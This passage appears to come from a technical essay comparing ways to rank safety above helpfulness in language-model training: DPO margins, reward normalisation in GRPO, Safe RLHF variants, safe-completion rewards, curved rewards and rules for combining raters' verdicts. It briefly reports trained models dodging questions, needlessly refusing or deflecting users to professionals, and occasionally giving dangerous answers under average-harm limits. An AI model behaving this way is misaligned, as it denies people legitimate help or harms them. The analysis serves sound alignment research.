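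Part of the explanation may be that the DPO loss depends only on a difference. Suppose the safe and the unsafe answer each start with a probability of 1%, and training cuts the safe one to 0.1% and the unsafe one to 0.0001%. The safe answer is now 1,000 times as likely as the unsafe one, so the loss has fallen, even though both answers have become rarer. The other 1.9% has gone to outputs outside the pair, which may be needless refusals or something worse. Cherednichenko and Klypa observed that preferred answers became less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO. Suan counters this with a penalty for moving either answer's probability away from the reference model.

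Another method in the same test, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), aims at a gap of a fixed size. It penalises the squared difference between the actual gap and a target *t*. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the average loss is lowest at

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,t = 0.96\,t,$$

so noise takes only 4% off the intended gap, however large the target is. This makes a squared loss better suited than the Bradley–Terry loss to teaching a chosen *M*. IPO as tested uses one target for all pairs, though, whereas a break would need a larger target for pairs that mix safe and unsafe answers. In the experiments it led to few needless refusals but made the models only slightly safer.

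### Estimating how much better one answer is

Safe-or-unsafe labels treat all violations alike. Some developers have instead set the margin for each pair of answers by how far apart the two are. The developers of Llama 2, a model released in 2023, asked raters to mark preferences with phrases such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and turned these into numbers.

Human ratings of this kind are expensive, and Feng and colleagues proposed to read the margins from a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts a text. Their method, Legend, works in four steps:

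1. A model without safeguards writes harmful answers to a set of harmful questions. A template such as "I cannot answer that" supplies the harmless ones.
2. The developer subtracts the representation of each harmful answer from that of its harmless counterpart and averages the results. The average gives a "safety direction".
3. For each real training pair, she measures how far apart the two answers lie along this direction.
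4. She sorts the distances into equal-sized groups. With three groups, the margins are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Legend tested its margins on two safety datasets with about 12,000 and 9,000 training pairs, using reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The reward models' accuracy at choosing the harmless answer rose by about 2% compared with training without margins. When a 6-billion-parameter model generated several answers and the reward model picked one, the win rate for harmlessness rose by about 10%. The only earlier automatic method trained several reward models and averaged their score gaps. Legend was 11 times as fast and had a win rate about 3% higher.

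These margins are not breaks, because they are at most 1 point and the procedure doesn't record whether an answer is acceptable. The groups are equal in size, so a third of the pairs receive the top margin even if every answer in the dataset is nearly harmless. The safety direction also comes from refusals, so it may partly measure how much an answer resembles a refusal. In the medicine example, it might place C further from the dangerous answer than B, which gives the correct dose.

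Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask raters for a judgment they may find easier than a number. A rater sees two comparisons, in which A beat B and C beat D, and says which preference is stronger. If it is the preference for A over B, then

$$r(A)-r(B)\;>\;r(C)-r(D).$$

During training, the current gap between C and D serves as the margin for A and B. The developer holds this margin fixed during each update because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. She also caps the margin to keep training stable.

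They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, a general dataset scored by language models, and first derived the strength judgments from those scores. The smaller model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 62.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. A fixed margin of 1 on every pair won 54.9%, and margins taken straight from the scores won 61.3%. The model picked the better of two unseen answers 71.2% of the time with or without the fixed margin.

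The safety results are mixed. On the safety questions of RewardBench, which tests whether a model chooses the better answer, the strength judgments raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.9%. When GPT-4.1-mini directly judged the strength of 5,000 training preferences, accuracy was 62.5%, slightly below the 64.1% of ordinary DPO. The safety gain therefore depended on the source of the judgments or the amount of data.

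Judgments of preference strength could encode a break. If every preference for an acceptable output over an unacceptable one counts as stronger than every preference between two acceptable outputs, the gap between acceptable and unacceptable outputs has to exceed the whole range of welfare, which is the bound for a collective break. The maximum on the margin might prevent this. The experiments did not require preferences to be ordered this way, so they taught adaptive finite gaps without putting acceptability first.

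### Self-Priority Alignment

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, state the aim of training as a lexicographic problem. The developer first makes the model as harmless as possible, or harmless enough, and then makes it as helpful as possible without losing any harmlessness. They consider it infeasible to solve these two problems in sequence for a large neural network, and approximate the solution with preference pairs. Their method needs no human labels:

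1. The model writes three or five answers to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness.
2. It writes an improved answer with these scores in view, and scores that as well.
3. The developer drops the prompt unless the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. She also drops it if the scores vary too much or carry no information.
4. She forms pairs in which the more harmless answer wins and helpfulness decides ties. The differences in the two scores must add up to a set minimum.
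5. The model trains on the pairs with a relative of DPO that adjusts for length and gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total score.

After training on only 300 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 9.62 to 9.90 for harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 for helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4o. A version that chose winners by a weighted sum of 90% harmlessness and 10% helpfulness also reached 9.90 for harmlessness, but only 6.17 for helpfulness. When the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was tested on prompts from another dataset, WildGuard, its harmlessness score rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but its helpfulness score fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

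The comparison with the weighted sum may not isolate the effect of the lexicographic rule. The description of the weighted-sum version includes no improved answers, so the versions may have differed in more than the rule. An improved answer that survives step 3 is better on both scores, so any weighted sum with positive weights would choose it too. The lexicographic order therefore matters only for pairs of original answers.

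The weights in step 5 weaken the order further, because they depend on the difference between the two answers' totals of harmlessness plus helpfulness. If one answer is three points more harmless and three points less helpful than the other, the totals are equal and the pair has a weight of zero. The model then learns nothing from the pair, even though harmlessness should have decided the ranking.

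According to an appendix to the paper, a finite weight λ on harmlessness can reproduce the lexicographic order. It is enough for λ to exceed twice the largest possible helpfulness score, divided by the smallest difference in harmlessness. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10, that means a weight above 20. By the earlier argument about ranges, any weight above 9 is enough, because helpfulness scores can differ by at most 9 points. The appendix also contains a proof that training finds the corresponding best policy, but the proof is for a squared loss with λ in its target, and the experiments used a different loss without λ. Self-Priority Alignment therefore puts all of its pairs in lexicographic order, but it teaches no particular gap and only approximates the policy that a strict priority would require.

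### Keeping the verdict separate

A developer can avoid the limit set by label noise if she doesn't teach the break. She trains one model to predict welfare and another to predict the collective verdict, and subtracts *M* whenever the second model predicts a "no" with a probability above one half. Suppose 2% of the verdict labels are wrong at random. The second model should then predict a "no" with a probability of about 98% for a clearly unacceptable output and about 2% for a clearly acceptable one. The first probability is still above one half and the second still below it, so the noise doesn't restrict *M*. If she also keeps the welfare score between 0 and 1, any *M* above 1 gives the right order wherever the verdict is right.

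The outputs that the second model wrongly accepts still set a minimum failure rate. Scores for borderline outputs also become more sensitive, since a rise from 49% to 51% in the predicted chance that an output is unacceptable lowers its score by the full *M*. A separate verdict lets the developer control the size of the break, but the policy still has to learn from a score that drops suddenly.

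## What happens to a large penalty during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning often shrinks a large penalty to a modest size, because common training algorithms rescale rewards before using them. Beyond a certain point, raising the break *M* hardly discourages unacceptable outputs any further, but it makes the differences in welfare among acceptable outputs too small to have much effect on training. Developers have tried penalising harm without an enormous *M*, but several of their methods control only the average harm of a model's outputs, so the model can still occasionally give a dangerous answer.

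### How normalisation caps the penalty

In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the policy generates a group of outputs for each prompt, say eight, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training then makes outputs with positive normalized scores more likely and outputs with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the normalized score.

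Suppose that seven outputs score 0 and the eighth, which is unacceptable, scores −*M*. The mean is −*M*/8, so the seven lie *M*/8 above it and the eighth lies 7*M*/8 below it. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(M/8)^2+(7M/8)^2}{8}}\;=\;\frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,M\;\approx\;0.33\,M,$$

and the normalised score of the unacceptable output is

$$\frac{-7M/8}{\sqrt{7}\,M/8}\;=\;-\sqrt{7}\;\approx\;-2.65.$$

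*M* cancels, so a penalty of 2 and a penalty of a million have the same effect on this output. But a larger penalty shrinks the welfare differences between the other outputs. If two acceptable outputs differ by 0.5 in welfare, the algorithm also divides that difference by about 0.33*M*. At *M* = 100, the result is 0.5/33, or about 0.015.

In a more realistic group, welfare scores vary. In the next table, three acceptable outputs score 0.75 on welfare, four score 0.25, and the eighth output scores 0.5 before the developer subtracts the break.

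| Break | Normalised score of the eighth output | Normalised lead of a 0.75 output over a 0.25 output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 2.16 |
| 1.1 | −2.21 | 1.19 |
| 2 | −2.49 | 0.73 |
| 10 | −2.64 | 0.15 |
| 100 | −2.65 | 0.015 |

Raising the break from 2 to 100 strengthens the push against the unacceptable output by about 6% and cuts the lead of the better acceptable outputs by 98%. Therefore, once the algorithm normalises rewards, the earlier bound on the odds of an unacceptable output, which falls exponentially as *M* grows, doesn't apply.

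The penalty interferes with learning about welfare only in groups that contain both acceptable and unacceptable outputs. If 10% of the policy's outputs are unacceptable, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one unacceptable output. Once training has reduced the failure rate to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do, and the model can learn about welfare from the rest. But on a prompt where the model still fails occasionally, it will learn little about which of its acceptable answers is best.

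If all eight outputs in a group are unacceptable, the penalty cancels out, because subtracting the mean removes anything that all the scores share. The algorithm then compares the unacceptable outputs on welfare alone and makes those that score highest more likely. On a prompt where 99% of the policy's outputs are unacceptable, this happens in 92% of groups. Scoring unacceptable outputs by severity would at least favour the least severe.

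A per-rater break causes more trouble than a collective one because rejection shares nearly always vary within a group. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.05. With 25 raters and a break of 26, just above the bound for a correct ranking, rejections alone give the scores a standard deviation of 1.3, and a welfare difference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.38. With 1,000 raters and a break of 1,001, it shrinks to 0.01. So the break that guarantees a correct ranking for a large panel is big enough to stop the model from learning about welfare.

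A developer can avoid most of this with a collective break just above 1. She can also normalise the welfare scores first and subtract the break afterwards. The break then keeps the size she chose, and if all eight outputs are unacceptable, training makes all of them less likely. Training is noisier this way, because algorithms subtract the mean partly to reduce noise.

### A fixed penalty on average harm

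Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalise a policy only when its average harm exceeds a limit. Let $\bar r$ be the policy's average reward for helpfulness, $\bar c$ its average harm as a *cost model* scores it, and *d* the limit. Training maximises

$$\bar r-\lambda\,\max\{0,\;\bar c-d\},$$

with a fixed weight λ. While the average stays within the limit, the penalty is zero and helpfulness alone counts.

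The certificate in the title is a theorem about the best policy under this objective. If every reward lies between −*R* and *R* and λ is at least *R*/ε, that policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. With *R* = 1 and ε = 0.01, λ has to be at least 100.

In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε loses more than *R* points, so its total is below zero. The proof therefore works only if the best policy within the limit, which incurs no penalty, has an average reward of zero or more. That condition is missing from the theorem. Suppose the only policy within the limit earns −1, and another earns 1 while exceeding the limit by 1.5ε. At λ = 1/ε, the second policy scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and wins, although its excess is larger than ε. The theorem holds if λ is doubled.

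A larger gap arises because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost rather than the cost of each answer. The cost model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be unsafe. If the limit on the average is 0.1, a policy could give nine harmless answers with a cost of 0 and one plainly dangerous answer with a cost of 1, and incur no penalty. Pandit and colleagues say they enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on every sample would make training brittle, because it would focus on the single worst violation.

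As a compromise between these two, the developer can penalise each output for its own excess and then average the penalties. In the example, the dangerous answer exceeds the limit by 0.9, so the average excess is 0.09, and with a λ of 30 the penalty would be 2.7 points. This penalty is never smaller than the penalty on the average.

Pandit and colleagues use this stricter version to choose among finished answers. In a test on 80 prompts with ten candidates each, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from a model trained with Safe RLHF. Helpful answers fell from 76 to 73, but answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 44 to 73.

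For training, they chose λ by trial and error and did not use *R*, so the theorem doesn't give a known ε for the models they tested.

They changed two things about Safe RLHF, the penalty and the cost model, and tested each change separately. Human evaluators judged one answer per prompt:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adjustable | 64.0% | 59.2% |
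| Safe RLHF's | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjustable | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. Changing the cost model, which estimates harm, raised it by 11 points with the old penalty and 23 with the new one. Improving the cost model therefore helped more than improving the penalty, at least on these prompts, which came from the researchers' own dataset.

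The old cost model treated most harmless answers as harmful. On 1,000 labelled examples, it flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe and missed none of the 534 unsafe ones. The new model, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. A different cut-off might have corrected some of the old model's errors, but its unadjusted scores gave a policy trained on them an incentive to avoid harmless answers.

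Pandit and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons. Safe RLHF trains its cost model on both comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, and five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. If a safe answer is repeatedly ranked below even safer ones, the comparisons can push its cost score above zero, into the unsafe range, despite its label. Pandit and colleagues therefore train the new cost model on labels alone.

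The new method did not increase refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, human judges found that its model responded properly to 225 of the 250 harmless prompts and correctly refused 191 of the 200 harmful ones. The Safe RLHF model responded properly to 221 harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 harmful ones.

With the multiplier λ tuned between 3 and 10, many answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a model out of its safeguards, remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, the cost model rated every answer safe, but many answers became much less helpful. The formula doesn't predict this loss, because once λ is large enough to keep the average within the limit, raising it further should leave the best policy unchanged. The loss probably arose in training, because the update weights harm 30 times as heavily as helpfulness whenever the average crosses the limit.

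### An adjustable multiplier, with and without a safety test

Safe RLHF, the 2023 method of Dai and colleagues, also limits average harm, but it treats λ as a price that changes during training. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar c-d)\},$$

where η sets how fast the price moves. If η is 5 and the average cost is 0.2 above the limit, λ rises by 1 in each round. Once the average falls below the limit, λ falls too, and harm becomes cheap again. The policy may therefore swing back and forth across the limit, and nothing guarantees that training stops on the right side.

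Safe RLHF also divides each update by 1 + λ. Helpfulness has a tenth of the total weight at λ = 9 and a hundredth at λ = 99. As with GRPO, a large penalty works mainly by reducing the other objective's influence.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that a model has to pass before the developer uses it:

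1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a smaller test set.
2. She trains a candidate with an adjustable multiplier, under a deliberately pessimistic limit. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold, which makes the candidate more likely to pass later.
3. The candidate answers the test prompts, and she calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
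4. If the bound is within the limit, she accepts the candidate. If not, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and she might go back to the earlier model.

For *m* test prompts, the bound in step 3 is

$$\hat c+t\,\frac{\hat s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\hat c$ is the average cost on the test prompts, $\hat s$ its standard deviation, and *t* a number from a standard statistical table. Suppose that there are 4,000 test prompts, the standard deviation is 5, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of error. Then *t* is about 1.28 and the margin is about 0.1, so a candidate passes a limit of zero only if its measured average is −0.1 or lower. The method's central theorem states that the chance of accepting a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most the chosen error rate.

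The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

Two other limitations seem more serious. First, the test covers only an average, as Safe RLHF's limit does. Second, the cost model learns only from comparisons, without the labels that set Safe RLHF's zero point. The certificate is statistically sound, but the cost's zero point is arbitrary because nothing in this training ties it to acceptability.

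In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed error rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. Thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so this result agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it. Another experiment used progressively tighter limits, from 0 to −12, with one training run at each. The new method met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

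The caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. For harmlessness, it rated the new method's answers better in 46% of cases and worse in 29%.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI's safe-completion training makes the reward a product. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives it as

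$$\text{reward}=h\cdot s,$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe or definite violation has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, a borderline one has a value in between, and an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy has *s* = 1.

Because the reward stays between 0 and 1, normalisation does little harm. If the eighth output in the earlier group scores zero, its normalised score is −1.46, and the better acceptable outputs score 1.80 higher than the weaker ones, compared with 0.015 higher with a break of 100.

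The drawback is that the reward tolerates gambling. Suppose that a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a probability *p* of turning out to be a severe violation, while a safe overview has a helpfulness of 0.6. The detailed answer has the higher expected reward whenever

$$0.9\,(1-p)>0.6,$$

which is true for any risk below one third. With a break of 10 it would win only if *p* were below 3%. Helpfulness can also pay for minor violations, since an answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.6 beats a fully safe one with *h* = 0.5.

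OpenAI's reward counts safe alternatives as helpful, which reduces the incentive to give the detailed answer. If the overview received a reward of 0.8, the detailed answer would have a higher expected reward only if its risk were below 11%.

The researchers compared the method with refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to decline. They trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and had another model grade their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored, on average, more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers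 think these extra failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

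The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which only sounded dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness, which is some evidence that it lost less helpfulness to needless caution. Among unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% of those from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from its predecessor, o3. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

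None of these comparisons includes a model trained with a large penalty, and the method also changes the example answers that the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. The results therefore show that safe completions work better than a strict choice between complying and refusing, but not that a reward that multiplies scores works better than one with a large penalty.

### Rewards that curve

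A curved reward makes low scores count for more than high ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transform the harmlessness score *r* around a threshold τ before adding it to helpfulness. The version that worked best was

$$\begin{cases}\ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\ 2\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

The formula is inspired by the *Inada conditions*, a set of assumptions about utility in economics. One is that the value of an extra unit of a good grows without limit as a person runs out of it. That condition is the closest to a break, and the formula replaces it with a straight line.

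The researchers then removed one part of the curve at a time. Without the logarithm, the model's win rate against a plain sum fell from 75% to 65% for harmlessness and rose from 52% to 60% for helpfulness. When they reduced the slope below the threshold from 2 to 1, the win rate for helpfulness fell to 7% because the model began to dodge questions. The win rate for harmlessness rose to 88%, but that figure excludes ties, which made up 82% of the comparisons. Nothing in the formula explains this result, since a gentler penalty should make a model less evasive. It may be an accident of one training run, in which case the other win rates may be unreliable too.

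Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a curve from a stated goal. They call an output good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(*r* − *r*_ref), where *r*_ref is the reference answer's score. They want to multiply each output's original probability by its chance of being good. Training near a reference model multiplies probabilities by the exponential of the reward, so the reward has to be the logarithm of that chance. For several qualities at once, the rewards add up:

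$$u(y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(y)-r_{i,\text{ref}}\big).$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If people judge each quality independently, the product is the probability that the output is good in every respect.

In one paper's example, the first answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and the second has chances of 45% and 99%. Their Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, so the balanced answer ranks higher.

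The curve also limits how much helpfulness can make up for harm, because no term can rise above zero. In the medicine example, suppose the chances of being harmless and of being helpful are 2% and 95% for the dangerous answer A, 95% and 80% for the correct answer B, and 99% and 5% for the refusal C. The products are about 0.02, 0.76 and 0.05, which puts the answers in the right order. But if the refusal's chance of being helpful were 1%, its product would be about 0.01 and the dangerous answer would rank above it. The formula treats uselessness and danger alike, so it doesn't put acceptability first.

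The choice of reference answer matters just as much. For a model trained only on harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", which is a sensible minimum. When they combined the two qualities, they used the original model's median harmlessness score as the reference. If most of that model's answers to a prompt are dangerous, its median answer is too, and a slightly less dangerous answer counts as good.

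In their experiments with small models, the transformed rewards improved on weighted sums at every distance from the reference model. Models trained on the raw harmlessness score often evaded questions by telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist, and the transformation made such replies much less common. Applying the transformation with the same reference score for every prompt gave worse results than not applying it, which is expected if scores mean different things for different prompts.

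### Algorithms that optimise in strict order

A developer can also avoid combining acceptability and welfare into one reward. The algorithms that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 keep a separate estimate of long-run value for each objective. In every situation, the simpler version works like this:

1. It finds the action with the highest estimated value for the first objective, such as safety.
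2. It keeps every action whose value is within a small tolerance of the best.
3. Among those, it finds the best action for the second objective, and so on down the list.

The tolerance keeps tiny estimation errors from determining every choice, but the proof of convergence to a strictly ordered optimum requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. A developer usually can't know that difference before training.

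For two objectives, Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result that holds for any tolerance. In the long run, the policy falls short of the best possible safety by at most

$$\frac{\text{tolerance}}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With a tolerance of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall can reach 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance, because small concessions add up over many steps.

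Both results assume a finite list of situations and require the algorithm to try every action in every situation repeatedly. A chatbot can't do this for every possible conversation. The algorithm would also have to try dangerous actions to learn about them, and its designers say it guarantees safety only at the end of training.

The second version trains a policy directly, as developers do with language models. It first improves safety, then improves welfare while keeping safety within a tolerance of the level already reached. An adjustable multiplier enforces this limit, as in Safe RLHF. But the algorithm bases the limit on the safety level it has reached, whereas a Safe RLHF developer has to choose one without knowing what is attainable.

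This advantage could be a drawback for a chatbot. If the safest policy the algorithm finds is to refuse every request, the algorithm can regain only as much helpfulness as the tolerance allows.

Each update in this second version is still a weighted sum of the objectives. To rank safety strictly above welfare, the algorithm shrinks the step size for welfare faster than the step size for safety, so the relative weight on safety grows without limit as training continues. Welfare can still improve because safety contributes less to each update as it approaches its best level. A real training run stops after a finite number of steps, so the relative weight on safety is still finite when training ends.

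## Whose rejections should make an output unacceptable?

Whose rejections should count depends on what the developer wants to learn from her raters. A pharmacist's rejection should count for more than a layperson's if she wants to know whether a dose is dangerous, but not if she wants to know whether people find a joke offensive. Ranking acceptability first doesn't settle whose rejections should count, because the raters' judgments must already have been combined into a verdict on which outputs are unacceptable.

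### Four rules for reaching a verdict

A developer can count an output as acceptable when at least a fixed share of raters accept it. She can also give every rater a veto, give vetoes only to designated experts, or let each group of raters veto a share of the outputs in proportion to the group's size.

In the medicine example, Raters 4 and 5 reject the dangerous dose (A), Rater 1 rejects the refusal (C), and nobody rejects the short, correct answer (B). Suppose Rater 5 is a pharmacist and the only expert.

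| Rule | Answers it excludes |
|---|---|
| Half must accept | None |
| 80% must accept | A |
| Every rater has a veto | A and C |
| Only the pharmacist has a veto | A |
| Groups have vetoes in proportion to their size | A |

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and check, but it depends only on how many raters object. If 30% of raters reject an output, they may have unrelated minor complaints, or they may all belong to one religious group that considers it the worst answer of all. The threshold treats these cases alike. If at least half the raters must accept an output, a group that makes up half the raters or fewer can't exclude anything by itself.

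Giving every rater a veto protects people when only one rater notices the danger. It also lets one careless rater exclude a good answer, which is more likely when there are more raters.

Giving experts a veto avoids many careless rejections, provided that they can use it only on matters they know about. A pharmacist, for example, should be able to reject an output because of the dose it recommends, but not because of a joke it contains. But experts can miss harms that the people affected would recognise at once.

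### What the raters are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. The designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against a prospective rater.

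In the *evidence* role, raters tell the designers something the designers don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's standards, such as what most people find offensive.

In the *authority* role, raters settle a question because of who they are, even if it has no correct answer. Coyne thinks a random or representative sample of the public can have this authority if the designers agree to be bound by its decisions, and compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

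Coyne recommends extension for matters of style, evidence for medical doses and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. The paper's advice on choosing raters and combining their judgments suggests a verdict rule for each role:

| Role | Example | Verdict rule | Raters' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this suit the company's style? | Majority, which the designers may overrule | Higher for raters who usually agree with the designers |
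| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose dangerous? | Expert veto or weighted vote | Higher for more reliable raters |
| Evidence about a community | Would people find this offensive? | Threshold on the share who reject it | Adjusted so that the sample matches the community |
| Authority | Should the model take sides in this dispute? | Majority, perhaps with protection for minorities | Equal, or adjusted for group membership |

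For questions of fact, the weights can come from the raters' past accuracy. Suppose the pharmacist judges doses correctly 95% of the time and each of the other four raters does so 60% of the time, whether or not the dose is dangerous, and that their mistakes are independent. A rejection by a rater who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of danger by *p*/(1 − *p*), and an acceptance divides them by the same factor. The factor is 19 for the pharmacist and 1.5 for each of the others.

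For answer A, the pharmacist and Rater 4 say no and three raters say yes. If the odds start out even, they become

$$\frac{19\times 1.5}{1.5^3}\approx 8.4,$$

which means that the dose is dangerous with a probability of about 89%, although most raters accepted it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which each rater's weight is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the pharmacist has 0.64 and each of the others 0.09. Even if the other four all accepted the dose, the odds of danger would still be almost 4 to 1, so with these figures a weighted vote gives the pharmacist a veto.

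The probability of danger at which the developer should reject an answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If giving a dangerous dose is 20 times as bad as withholding a safe one, she should reject an answer whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21. The raters' unequal weights apply only to the acceptability vote. The other raters may judge clarity as well as the pharmacist does, so all five can have equal weights for welfare.

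When a developer uses raters to learn a community's standards, she should weight them by their group's share of the community rather than by their accuracy. If a group makes up 20% of the community but only 10% of the raters, each rater from that group should get twice the average weight. She should also keep the share of raters who reject an output instead of reducing it to a yes or no too early, because she is trying to learn how widely people object.

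The wording of the question matters too. According to Coyne, a question much like the one in the acceptability vote invites raters to exercise authority. For an answer about a dose, it would be better to ask raters whether the answer is dangerous, given what they know. Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality, with its own raters and instructions. A developer could run one acceptability vote on danger and another on offensiveness, and exclude any output that fails either.

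Mixing extension with authority makes little sense. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its designers can't also claim that the public made the decision. Coyne warns that such a claim can appear to shift responsibility for harm away from the company, even though the company has kept control.

Majority rule is a natural default when raters have authority. According to Coyne, part of its appeal is that people who lose one vote may win the next. A minority that loses every vote on the same kind of question doesn't have that consolation, which is a reason to give it some power to block outputs.

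### Three reasons to exclude an output

Dong and colleagues examine how much power a minority should have to block an output. Their rules return a set of acceptable outputs, which may contain every output or none, and leave the choice of a winner to a later step. A collective verdict on acceptability also sorts outputs without choosing a winner. They give three reasons to exclude an output: too few people accept it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better output is available.

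A threshold deals with the lack of support. For when a better output is available, the paper proposes the *disapproval Smith set*, which compares outputs in pairs. A rater counts in favour of B over A if she accepts B and rejects A, or if she rejects both but prefers B. Her preference doesn't count if she accepts both. An output belongs to the set if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other output. If any outputs are accepted by everyone, the set contains exactly those.

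Among the five raters, this leaves only B. The refusal fails even though four people accept it. With a collective break, it would lose as many points as the dangerous dose, which seems too severe for a penalty. The comparison is more useful for choosing among outputs that have already passed.

### The disapproval veto core

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Under the *disapproval veto core*, a group *S* of raters can block an output if every member rejects it and

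$$\text{share of outputs that every member prefers to it} \;>\; 1-\frac{|S|}{n},$$

where |*S*| is the size of the group and *n* the number of raters. Larger groups therefore need to agree on fewer better outputs. The core consists of the outputs that no group can block.

Raters 4 and 5 both prefer B and C, two thirds of the answers, to the dangerous answer, A. Two of the five raters can block an answer if they both prefer more than 0.6 of the answers to it, so these two can block A. Rater 1 prefers two thirds of the answers to the refusal, but a single rater needs more than 0.8, so Rater 1 cannot block it. The core therefore contains B and C.

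The paper measures protection by *veto power*, the largest share of outputs that a group of a given size can exclude however the other raters vote. Under the disapproval veto core, a group of *s* of the *n* raters has a veto power of *s*/*n*, so a fifth of the raters can exclude a fifth of the outputs. Moulin showed that no rule can give every group more veto power than this without sometimes excluding every output.

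A further theorem supports the disapproval veto core as a minimum. It concerns rules under which every exclusion can be traced to a particular group of raters, and it assumes four conditions:

1. If a united minority rejects everything and the majority has exactly the opposite preferences, the minority can block its worst outputs in proportion to its size.
2. Whether a group can block an output depends only on the votes and preferences of its members.
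3. A group that can block an output can still do so if a member comes to prefer more of the alternatives to it.
4. The group can also still block it if a member accepts more of the alternatives.

Dong and colleagues prove that any rule meeting these conditions excludes at least everything that the disapproval veto core excludes.

However, the core can include an output that nobody accepts. Suppose three raters judge four outputs. Each rater ranks a different one of the first three outputs last and the fourth output second to last, and rejects both. A single rater can block her last choice, so the core excludes the first three outputs, even though two raters accept each of them. The fourth output stays in the core because the raters don't agree on enough better alternatives to block it.

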